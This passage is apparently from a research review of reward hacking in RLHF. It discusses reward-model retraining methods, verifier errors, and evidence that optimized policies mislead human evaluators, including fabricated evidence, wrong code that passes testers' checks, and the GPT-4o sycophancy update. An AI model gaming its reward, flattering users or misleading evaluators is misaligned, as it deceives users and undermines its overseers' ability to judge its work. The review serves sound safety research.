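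The paper's own method, Dynalize, uses a language model to review samples of the policy's replies during training and list the exploits it identifies. The language model listed 20, such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

The team then tested whether these examples could fix the reward model. They paired replies to the same prompt and used an automatic judge to check each reply for the listed exploits. The preferred reply had none and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, an average of 750 per exploit, compared with the 20 to 100 that InternLM2's developers used for each patch.

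The retrained reward model was right on 78.61 percent of test comparisons, up from 78.48. A policy trained against it improved on MindEval and then got worse while its reward kept climbing. Baldo and colleagues plot this second decline but don't give its size or the number of runs.

| | Adv-RM | Dynalize retraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the exploits came from | A policy trained to find disagreements between reward models | Ordinary policy training |
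| Preferred answer in each new pair | From the starting policy, with an above-average score | From policy training, with a top-quarter score and no listed exploit |
| New pairs | About 1,000 per round | About 15,000 |
| Rounds of retraining | Two | One |
| Policy training afterwards | Stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps | Improved, then declined |

### What the new pairs could teach

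The choice of preferred answers may explain part of the conflict. Adv-RM took them from the starting policy, before any optimization against the reward model. Baldo and colleagues took theirs from policy training and kept only replies that the old reward model already scored highly.

Suppose the old reward model overrates both stacked questions and an authoritative tone, but only stacked questions are on the list. The preferred replies are then likely to have the authoritative tone, because it helped them reach the top quarter. The new pairs correct the score for stacked questions, but they can also make the reward model favour the tone more. Lang and colleagues' synthetic labels had a similar weakness when the old reward model chose the better answer.

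The repairs by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also worked better when they used comparisons against a separate reference policy. Baldo and colleagues could test this explanation by keeping their rejected replies and replacing the preferred ones with replies from the starting policy.

Retraining can also create a new error. More than half of the 20 listed exploits involve needlessly long replies, so the rejected reply in a pair was probably often the longer one. A reward model can learn from such pairs that shorter is better. After retraining, Dynalize found an exploit that was not on the earlier list: ending a conversation with a word or two, such as "Night."

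In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found this kind of overcorrection in published reward models. They measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on school mathematics problems, then repeated the test with the correct answer made wordier. An older model gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, gave them lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

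An exploit that retraining creates differs from those in the earlier example with four bad outputs, where every error was already present in the original reward model. Scoring the terse replies with the old reward model would distinguish the two cases. If the old model already overrated them, the policy had moved on to the next available exploit. If only the new model does, retraining introduced the error.

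### How different the new exploits were

With the retrained reward model, Dynalize listed 15 exploits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. But at least seven of the 15 closely resemble earlier ones.

| Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Asking two or more questions in one reply | The same, listed twice |
| Restating the patient's words at length | The same, listed twice |
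| Offering the patient a menu of options | Packing several possible answers into a question |
| Explaining why a technique works | Explaining the evidence for discussing a topic |
| Wrapping a question in hypotheticals | Padding a message with hypothetical scenarios |
| No close match | Ending with a word or two |
| No close match | Asking how an exercise felt before the patient has tried it |

The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a general form of this problem, in which an AI system barred from one behaviour often switches to the closest one still allowed. The near-repeats fit that description, but they would also appear if retraining had only partly corrected the original errors.

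The way Dynalize finds exploits could also produce some of the overlap. Its instructions give stacked questions, formulaic openings and excessive length as typical examples, so the language model would probably report some of these in any run. The length of the list isn't a good measure of progress either, since Dynalize can add at most one exploit every five training steps.

The 15 exploits also came from a run in which Dynalize penalized each one as it appeared, so they may not be the exploits that caused the rating to decline in the unpenalized run. For the original reward model, Baldo and colleagues had checked the unpenalized policy's replies against the full list of 20 exploits. More than 90 percent of the replies had at least one, and the average was over four. They don't report the same count for the retrained reward model, which would show whether the old exploits had disappeared.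 If most of them remained after retraining on 15,000 targeted pairs, missing coverage would be a poor explanation.

Some of the decline may come from repetition across replies rather than from errors in scoring individual ones. About half of the original decline was on one of MindEval's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases. Opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, but by the end of training about 60 percent of replies opened that way. Even an accurate reward model that scores one reply at a time can push a policy towards whichever opening scores best, and retraining may only replace one overused opening with another.

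Giving the reward model access to the repetition did not prevent the decline. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy over several turns of conversation, with the policy's earlier replies included in the reward model's input when it scored each new one. The MindEval rating still rose and then fell.

### When the search finds nothing more

Adv-RM's search can fail because the target reward model has become accurate or because both reward models now make the same mistakes. Shared errors cause no disagreement, as in Anthropic's test with two reward models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

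No closer analysis of the scores can get around it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a group of judges can't detect an error they all share by comparing their scores. In simplified form, write judge $j$'s score for an answer as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies from answer to answer,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

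Every judge gives the same score whether an answer is better by $h$ or all the judges overrate it by $h$. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality.

Shared errors are common in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same preferences and found several exploits that all five rewarded. In one task, lists made up about 8 percent of the labelled answers, but roughly half of the policy's answers after it was trained against the five models' average score. Reward models built on the same pretrained model shared more errors than those with separate pretraining. The two reward models in Adv-RM's simulation had the same pretrained base and preference data, and differed only in the random seeds that set the data order, so they probably shared many errors.

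The search also finds cruder exploits than ordinary training does. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against an uncorrected reward model for three times the best number of steps. The policy produced a successful exploit on only about 8 percent of test prompts, compared with 100 percent for the search. Its answers were often good apart from minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Correcting the reward model so that gibberish and missing punctuation no longer score well doesn't obviously address those quirks.

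Resistance to one search for exploits is also weak evidence of resistance to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models to resist automated edits that make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Training against one type of edit reduced that type's success rate from 95 to 68 percent. Another type still succeeded 97 percent of the time, down from 99, although it needed an average of 76 edits instead of 49.

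### Delay or cure

Adv-RM's longer training runs may likewise mean only that overoptimization takes longer to appear. In every new pair, the preferred answer comes from the starting policy and the rejected one is unusual, so the reward model might learn to give lower scores to unusual answers. That would act much like a stronger KL penalty. Tamber and colleagues found that policies trained against their more robust reward models moved less far from the starting policy, although a judge model also slightly preferred those policies' answers. Bukharin and colleagues report quality by training step, so the policies they compared may have been at different KL distances.

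The formula of Gao and colleagues allows a rough check. Under that formula, quality returns to its starting level at a distance of $e^{\alpha/\beta}$. If distance grows in proportion to training steps and $\alpha$ stays the same, lasting three times as long means that $\alpha/\beta$ has risen by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The highest quality gain along the way is

$$\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ was 3 before the correction, this gain should more than double. In the simulation, the best gold score improved only slightly, which looks more like slower movement than a much more accurate reward model. This check is weak because the two- to threefold delay came from the experiment with human preferences, and the formula might not fit either experiment. Plotting gold scores against KL distance would be a better test.

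In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show how blocking an exploit can cause a delay. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model judging its answers. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They first fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 such patterns at low, controlled rates. They then calculated each pattern's exposure by multiplying how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it.

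In the 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the pattern with the highest exposure always took hold first. Lyu and colleagues then repeated two of those runs, using a rule to block that pattern. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern. The rule worked perfectly, so a faulty repair can't explain the new exploit.

The time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If the same relationship held for Adv-RM, a threefold delay would mean that the next exploit had about a third of the exposure of those Adv-RM removed. But Lyu and colleagues had planted all 14 patterns, so a replacement was always available. Without planting, the policy produced these patterns too rarely for any to become common within 300 steps.

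A new exploit after one round of retraining is therefore unsurprising. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs grading rubrics instead of reward models. After the first repair, another search found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, and a second round patched it. Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases. Their result supports this for one correction, but it can't show whether the harm would have shrunk with more rounds, especially since they don't report the size of the second decline.

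Adv-RM's search for reward model errors succeeded less often each round, and policies improved for two rounds but gained little after that. The harm from the errors it can find seems to shrink quickly, but errors shared by both reward models could remain uncorrected.

### What penalties during training add

Dynalize was designed to correct exploits without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, the language model reads 32 recent replies and can add one penalty for an exploit it finds. A smaller model then checks every new reply and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. Dynalize drops a penalty once the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

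The penalties take effect while the policy is still training, so the team doesn't have to train a new reward model or restart the policy's training. With the original reward model, the final MindEval rating was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. The rating in the penalized run still fell from a peak of 3.92, but by much less than in the unpenalized run. Penalties also improved ratings with the retrained reward model, so retraining on 15,000 new pairs had left errors that the penalties could reduce.

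But Dynalize can penalize an exploit only after the language model detects it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with a monitor that could detect some exploits but not others. When the researchers penalized the exploits it detected, the policies ended up using the undetected ones at a high rate.

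## Retraining against answers that can be checked

In mathematics, programming and games, a program can label outputs instead of a person or a language model. It compares the final answer with a key, runs the code against tests, or records whether the player won. Developers can label as many of the current policy's outputs as they like, and the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a retrained reward model still misjudges those outputs, the errors are mostly due to the model rather than the labels.

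A learned reward model can be useful even when a developer has a checker that could serve as the reward. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a long solution, while a checker gives only one result at the end, so a PRM can help the policy learn which steps helped. A learned model may also accept a correct answer that a checker rejects because it can't parse the format.

### Step rewards from final answers

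Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe PRIME, which updates a PRM throughout training without anyone labelling steps. The PRM is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and its reward for an answer is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

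Each term in the sum is the reward for one token. If the PRM gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\,\beta$.

At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each problem, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The PRM learns to predict these marks from the total $r_\phi(y)$, which also determines the token rewards. The policy then trains on both the token rewards and the checker's marks.

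To find out whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues trained a PRM on 500,000 extra examples generated by other models. They ran reinforcement learning once with this PRM frozen and once with updates. In a third run, the PRM began as a copy of the starting policy, with no reward training, and learned only from rollouts, the answers the policy wrote during training. They then paired right and wrong rollouts and counted how often each PRM scored the right one higher.

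The frozen PRM started out accurate but gradually got worse. Both updated PRMs improved, and updating also led to a better policy. The PRM with no earlier reward training did best by a wide margin.

Cui and colleagues attribute the frozen PRM's decline to distribution shift. The result is also evidence against data volume as the explanation, since the 500,000 extra examples gave the frozen PRM no advantage. But those examples came from other models, so the frozen PRM had never trained on the policy's answers, even those from the starting policy. A fairer comparison would use a frozen PRM trained on plenty of labeled samples from the starting policy.

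Some of the decline may come from the policy's improvement rather than from exploits, because a better policy's wrong answers are more plausible and harder to reject. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a learned verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger. The updated PRMs became more accurate even though their policies were improving, so new labels seem to help with plausible mistakes too.

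Two other tests suggest that the PRM's accuracy wasn't the main limit on the policy. When the PRM trained on each batch of rollouts before scoring it, its accuracy rose, but the policy did about as well as it did without this change. PRMs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average test scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 percent. If misspecification were the cause of overoptimization, larger reward models should do better, but every policy also received the checker's verdict, which could have hidden a difference.

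### A policy that sees only the learned reward

In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the policy's only source of reward was a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that read the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution. The checker's verdict affected training only through updates to the reward model.

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem and trains on the reward model's scores.
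2. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, identifies solutions with the right final answer. One of these, picked at random, becomes the positive example.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the checker agrees that the answer is wrong, the rewritten solution becomes the negative example.
4. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one.

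The researchers use the checker to pick positive examples because it is more reliable when it accepts a solution than when it rejects one. In their test, 96 percent of the solutions it accepted were right, but it accepted only 63 percent of the right ones, so a rejected solution could easily be correct.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
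|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.9 percent for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but their five scores average 29.2. At around step 120 of the frozen run, the reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1 and accuracy began to fall. Accuracy fell most on competition problems, where Qwen dropped from 20.2 to 1.4 percent on one benchmark. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed at around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updated reward model beat the checker by only half a point, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that updates prevent collapse than that they improve on a checker.

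An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the collapse. The frozen reward model was right on 89.4 percent of a standard benchmark, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout training. The errors that caused the frozen run to collapse must have been on outputs that the benchmark hardly covered, which is what the missing-coverage explanation predicts.

It is less clear how the updates corrected those errors. The negative examples are altered versions of correct solutions, not the policy's own mistakes. So if the policy learned to write worthless output that scored well, that output would almost never enter the reward model's training data. If all 16 solutions to a problem were exploits, Cooper would have no positive example and would skip the problem.

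Training on artificial mistakes can partly carry over to real ones. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a verifier trained on deliberately broken programs rejected 91 percent of programs broken in familiar ways, but only 74 percent of naturally occurring wrong repairs from other systems. Cooper's reward model may have generalized in the same way. Or constantly changing the reward model may have helped by itself, as it may have in the Atari experiments. Updating the reward model on the same schedule, but with pairs built from the starting policy's solutions, would show whether rollouts from the current policy were necessary.

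Training against a frozen reward model doesn't always collapse. *SWE-World* (2026) compared two reward models for software engineering agents. Training stayed stable with the one that reasoned before judging, but with the other, which was less precise, the policy learned after about 20 steps to submit short, invalid solutions. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies fooled language-model judges by appending an already solved problem to their answer, but only when the researchers left out rules such as allowing just one final answer.

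### More rollouts or newer ones

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, retrained a PRM in longer rounds on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round of the method, AgentPRM, begins with the current policy playing thousands of games. The label for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the average result of the games that included it:

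$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|} \sum_{g \in G(s,a)} R_g,$$

where $G(s,a)$ is the set of those games and $R_g$ is the reward that game $g$ earned from that point on, with later rewards discounted. The PRM learns to predict these averages. The policy then trains against the PRM, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

The table shows a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on unseen games. In the last column, the policy proposes 16 actions at each turn and takes the one the PRM scores highest.

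| Policy | Alone | PRM used for choosing | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | Round one | 67.9% |
| After round one | 73.9% | Round one | 84.3% |
| After round two | 85.8% | Round two | 88.8% |
| After round three | 88.1% | Round three | 91.0% |

Success levelled off within each round and rose again in the next. Choudhury attributes each plateau to the policy exploiting the PRM beyond its training data, and the recovery to retraining. But the first PRM was still useful when round one ended. Choosing actions with it raised the new policy's success by 10 points, even though it had no labels on that policy's games. Policies trained against the same PRM also reached 82 percent when half of their training situations came from an expert's games, and 84 percent when a prompt encouraged them to explore strategies. Much of the gain in round two may therefore have come from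 further exploration or from moving the KL reference, rather than from a better PRM.

Retraining here also keeps the PRM up to date with the policy, a purpose that none of the four explanations covers. Each label reflects how well the previous policy did after an action, so the correct label changes as the policy improves. If picking up a mug leads to a step that the old policy usually failed, picking up the mug deserves a higher score once a new policy can manage that step. A PRM can therefore go out of date even if it was perfectly accurate about the policy that supplied its data.

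Choudhury also looked at the number of rollouts used to train the PRM. With a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success fell from 82 to 70 percent after 400 steps of policy training, while the PRM's score kept rising. Scores also rose for several PRMs trained on separate parts of the data, so comparing them didn't reveal the drop in success.

For 70,000 rollouts, the paper reports success rates but not the PRM's score, so we can't tell how much the gap between them shrank. In the main runs, success levelled off instead of falling, but the paper gives the number of rollouts in those runs as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another. The 10,000-rollout run also peaked well above round one's 73.9 percent, so the number of rollouts was probably not the only difference.

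More rollouts should help by reducing noise in the labels. Suppose an action leads to success half the time, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If only one game includes the action, its label is off by 0.5. Averaging seven games reduces the typical error to about 0.19. Replacing the 10,000 games with 10,000 newer ones would leave the labels just as noisy.

Another experiment suggests that quantity matters. With 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. Choudhury then blended the PRM's labels with estimates based on 70,000 games by a reference policy that succeeded 65 percent of the time. Training became much steadier, and success reached 82 percent. The reference policy was no better than the starting policy, so the extra games didn't cover more advanced play. Either their number or the blending stabilized training.

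New rollouts can reveal errors in situations that earlier policies rarely reached. Collecting more rollouts also makes the labels more reliable in situations those policies did reach. A retraining loop that replaces a large old dataset with a small new one could therefore add more error through noisy labels than it removes through better coverage. Dataset size also mattered in the four simulated rounds, even though the labels there had no noise of this kind.

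### Fresh samples without independent labels

Some newer methods update a verifier on current outputs without a checker to label them. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains a model on test problems and compares a frozen verifier with one updated on filtered samples of the model's own outputs. Freezing the verifier led to worse results on all five benchmarks. The frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy improved, while the updated verifier's fell.

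Updating the verifier failed in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators that judge their own pictures. The researchers retrained the verifier on the current policy's pictures every 2,000 steps, but the verifier supplied the labels itself. Its agreement with an outside panel recovered briefly after each update and then declined, and the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. Each update used fresh samples but gave the verifier no new information about their quality. If the same holds for mathematics, constant updating alone wouldn't explain Cooper's success, and the checker's labels must have contributed.

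If the policy and verifier are the same model, adding some correct labels may not stop scores from inflating, because training the model as a policy can also make it approve more of its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains such a model on examples with known labels and on fresh outputs that the model labels itself. To counter the inflation, it adds a penalty for approving answers in a set that should fail.

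Filtering fresh labels can also remove the most useful ones. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a policy to quote evidence from long documents before answering questions. Every 20 steps, they update the reward model that scores the evidence, using only high-scoring evidence that led to a correct answer and low-scoring evidence that led to a wrong one. This filter removes lucky guesses, but also wrong answers whose evidence scored highly, which are the examples most likely to reveal an exploit.

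### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make mistakes too. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can make it stagnate or collapse.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an exact checker with deliberately degraded versions. Under one lenient version, the policy learned to pad its answers with extra citations, and in every replication it earned less true reward than a policy trained with the exact checker. Overoptimization can therefore happen without a learned reward model. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward also rose under a fixed, imperfect checker while its correctness fell.

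Many checkers also use a language model to judge the parts that rules can't handle. During training with the checker from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which led the language-model judge to approve wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. If a developer had retrained a reward model on the original checker's verdicts, the fresh labels would have taught it to reward the same exploit, as fresh human labels can when the labeller makes the same mistake.

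### When the outcome reward protects the policy

A policy can also do well despite a bad reward model if part of its reward comes from the checker. In the reward Guan and colleagues use, a properly formatted answer earns 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.6, and the reward model can add at most 0.3 for evidence. A wrong answer therefore gets at most 0.4, while a properly formatted correct one gets at least 0.7. The policy can't gain by giving a wrong answer instead of a correct one, however badly the reward model errs.

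PRIME has no such limit. In its simplest version, an answer's total reward is the checker's 1 or 0 plus $r_\phi(y)$, so a wrong answer can get a higher reward than a correct one if its $r_\phi(y)$ is more than 1 point higher. The checker's reward still counteracts large errors, which may be why PRIME's frozen PRM lost accuracy without causing a collapse like the one in Cooper's frozen run.

The policy's protection depends on how developers combine the rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), adding the checker's reward on 10 percent of the data neither delayed reward hacking nor reliably improved the final policy. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that centres the PRM's scores separately for correct and incorrect answers, so incorrect answers can't gain as a group. Without this step, the PRM's scores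 could lead to reward hacking and lower accuracy.

Policies trained without any outcome reward have had mixed results. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), training a small Qwen model with each of three ready-made PRMs reduced its accuracy from about 53 percent to between 0 and 2 percent within 40 steps. But *rePIRL* (2026) reports a 13.6 percent improvement on a mathematics benchmark using only a PRM's rewards.

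The checker can also guide the policy indirectly. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, trained a policy only to raise the score of a learned critic, which they kept updating on newly checked answers. Accuracy on four kinds of puzzle rose by 5 to 14 points over the starting policy. Repeating the experiment with a frozen critic would test how much the updates help more directly than PRIME's comparison does, because PRIME's policy was also trained on an outcome reward.

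## When fresh labels repeat the labeller's mistake

People who judge essays, advice or long arguments also make mistakes, and retraining can't remove a mistake they repeat on every new batch. The reward model learns it again from more examples, much as Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer kept copying through 19 retrainings. Simulations with a gold reward model can't show this problem.

### A numerical example

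Suppose a policy answers factual questions. At the start, 60 percent of its answers are correct, 35 percent are plainly wrong, and 5 percent are wrong but persuasive, with invented figures and a confident tone. Labellers prefer correct answers to plainly wrong ones 95 percent of the time. But they have little time to check facts, so they prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one 80 percent of the time.

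The first reward model was trained on few persuasive wrong answers and happens to score them the same as correct ones. The team optimizes a policy against it with $\tau = 0.5$, collects many fresh labels on that policy's answers, and retrains. The new reward model matches the labellers' preferences exactly. It scores a persuasive wrong answer $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39 points, above a correct one, so optimization multiplies the wrong answer's odds relative to the correct one by $e^{1.39/0.5} = 16$.

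| Policy | Correct | Wrong but persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 5% |
| Trained against the first reward model | 92% | 8% |
| Trained from the start again, after retraining | 43% | 57% |
| After any later round | 43% | 57% |

Retraining looks successful by the usual measures, but the share of correct answers falls from 92 to 43 percent. When one answer is correct and the other persuasive, the new reward model always ranks the persuasive one higher. This agrees with the labellers 80 percent of the time, which is the most any model could achieve. If the same labellers compared the two optimized policies, they would prefer the newer one about 65 percent of the time. Only a judge who checked the facts would notice the drop in correct answers.

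According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), labellers who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and a reward model is likely to learn that bias because it always shifts the labels in the same direction. Random mistakes would do less damage, as they do with automatic checkers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general formula for how far optimization spreads such a trait. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers have the trait, optimization changes that share by

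$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ over answers with and without the trait, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. A few very high scores can dominate $m_1$. The reward model may therefore score corrections higher on average, yet strong optimization can still make the policy more sycophantic.

Telling the labeller to avoid the mistake may not prevent it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of Gemma, a language model that judged answers by written principles. The principles explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model rewarded it.

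### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people misjudge a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- **Reading questions.** The policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them.
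- **Programming.** The policy wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built for the task and another against a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had written each answer.

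| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only questions that both policies got wrong, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the increase in those rates.

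The evaluators worked at least as hard on the optimized policies' answers as on the starting policies'. For programs, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests. But the optimized policy's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the optimized policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set. The starting policy's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 percent of the full set.

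On the reading questions, the optimized policies argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer can look well sourced until someone checks the sources, and that preference labelling skips this check because it is expensive.

#### What fresh labels would have taught

Wen and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on these judgements, so the effects of retraining are inferred here. With the task-specific reward, 58.5 percent of the new labels would have been wrong, which is worse than guessing, compared with 48.2 percent with the general reward. A reward model trained on either set would have learned little about correctness, but it could have learned that people approve of consistent arguments with quotations. The programming labels would have been more useful, since the evaluators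 still rejected just over half of the wrong programs.

The evaluators judged one answer at a time, whereas most reward models train on comparisons. Seeing two conflicting answers side by side might have helped the evaluators notice the wrong one.

The researchers also trained policies directly on true correctness and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the questions. The policies became more correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. Most of the increase in misleading answers therefore came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

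#### An objection to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and it learned to give answers that sounded right instead. They repeated the run that used the general reward model, with a newer Llama model and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

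*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have enough time to check a long text.

The objection weakens the study as evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and the finding that people approved more of the optimized policies' wrong answers still stands. They also found that truncation was less severe in the programming task, and they doubt it explains most of the effect there.

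The researchers' new run may even support the shared-blind-spot explanation, because the policy improved once the reward model could see what it needed to judge an answer. But the policy also got the full passages, which could also explain the improvement. When the researchers shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy fell to near chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the other changes must have helped stop it.

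### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in a released product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

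Several checks missed the problem. The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the company's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users.

This resembles the numerical example. User approval was both part of the training signal and the main evidence in the user trial, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing a bias towards pleasing users. The expert testers were closer to independent judges, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

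The statements support the view that user feedback carried a bias into training, but they don't show how much of the problem it caused. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The problem may therefore have come partly from how the company weighted its signals, and not only from the ratings.

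The statements also don't specify whether the company trained a reward model on the ratings, or which model's replies users had rated, so the episode isn't a direct test of iterated RLHF. Training the same update without the user ratings would have shown how much the ratings mattered, but neither statement mentions such a run.

Most of the remedies changed how OpenAI judges its models. It added tests for sycophancy to its launch process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. Problems such as deception and unreliability can now block a launch even if the measured results look good. OpenAI also said it was revising how it uses feedback to put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

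### Giving labellers more information

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better-informed labels lead to a better policy. A chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A larger language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations. In one version it judged them right after choosing a product, and in the other it first learned whether the product met its requirements.

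When a policy was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while its real usefulness fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When the feedback was given after the outcome, satisfaction and usefulness rose together.

The researchers then had 200 people try chatbots trained with DPO on the two kinds of feedback.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
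|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so fresh labels collected at that point would not have trained a reward model to prefer the honest one. This is the most direct evidence here that what labellers know can determine whether a policy improves or gets worse. But the training labels came from a simulated shopper, and Liang and colleagues did not retrain on the optimized policy's conversations.

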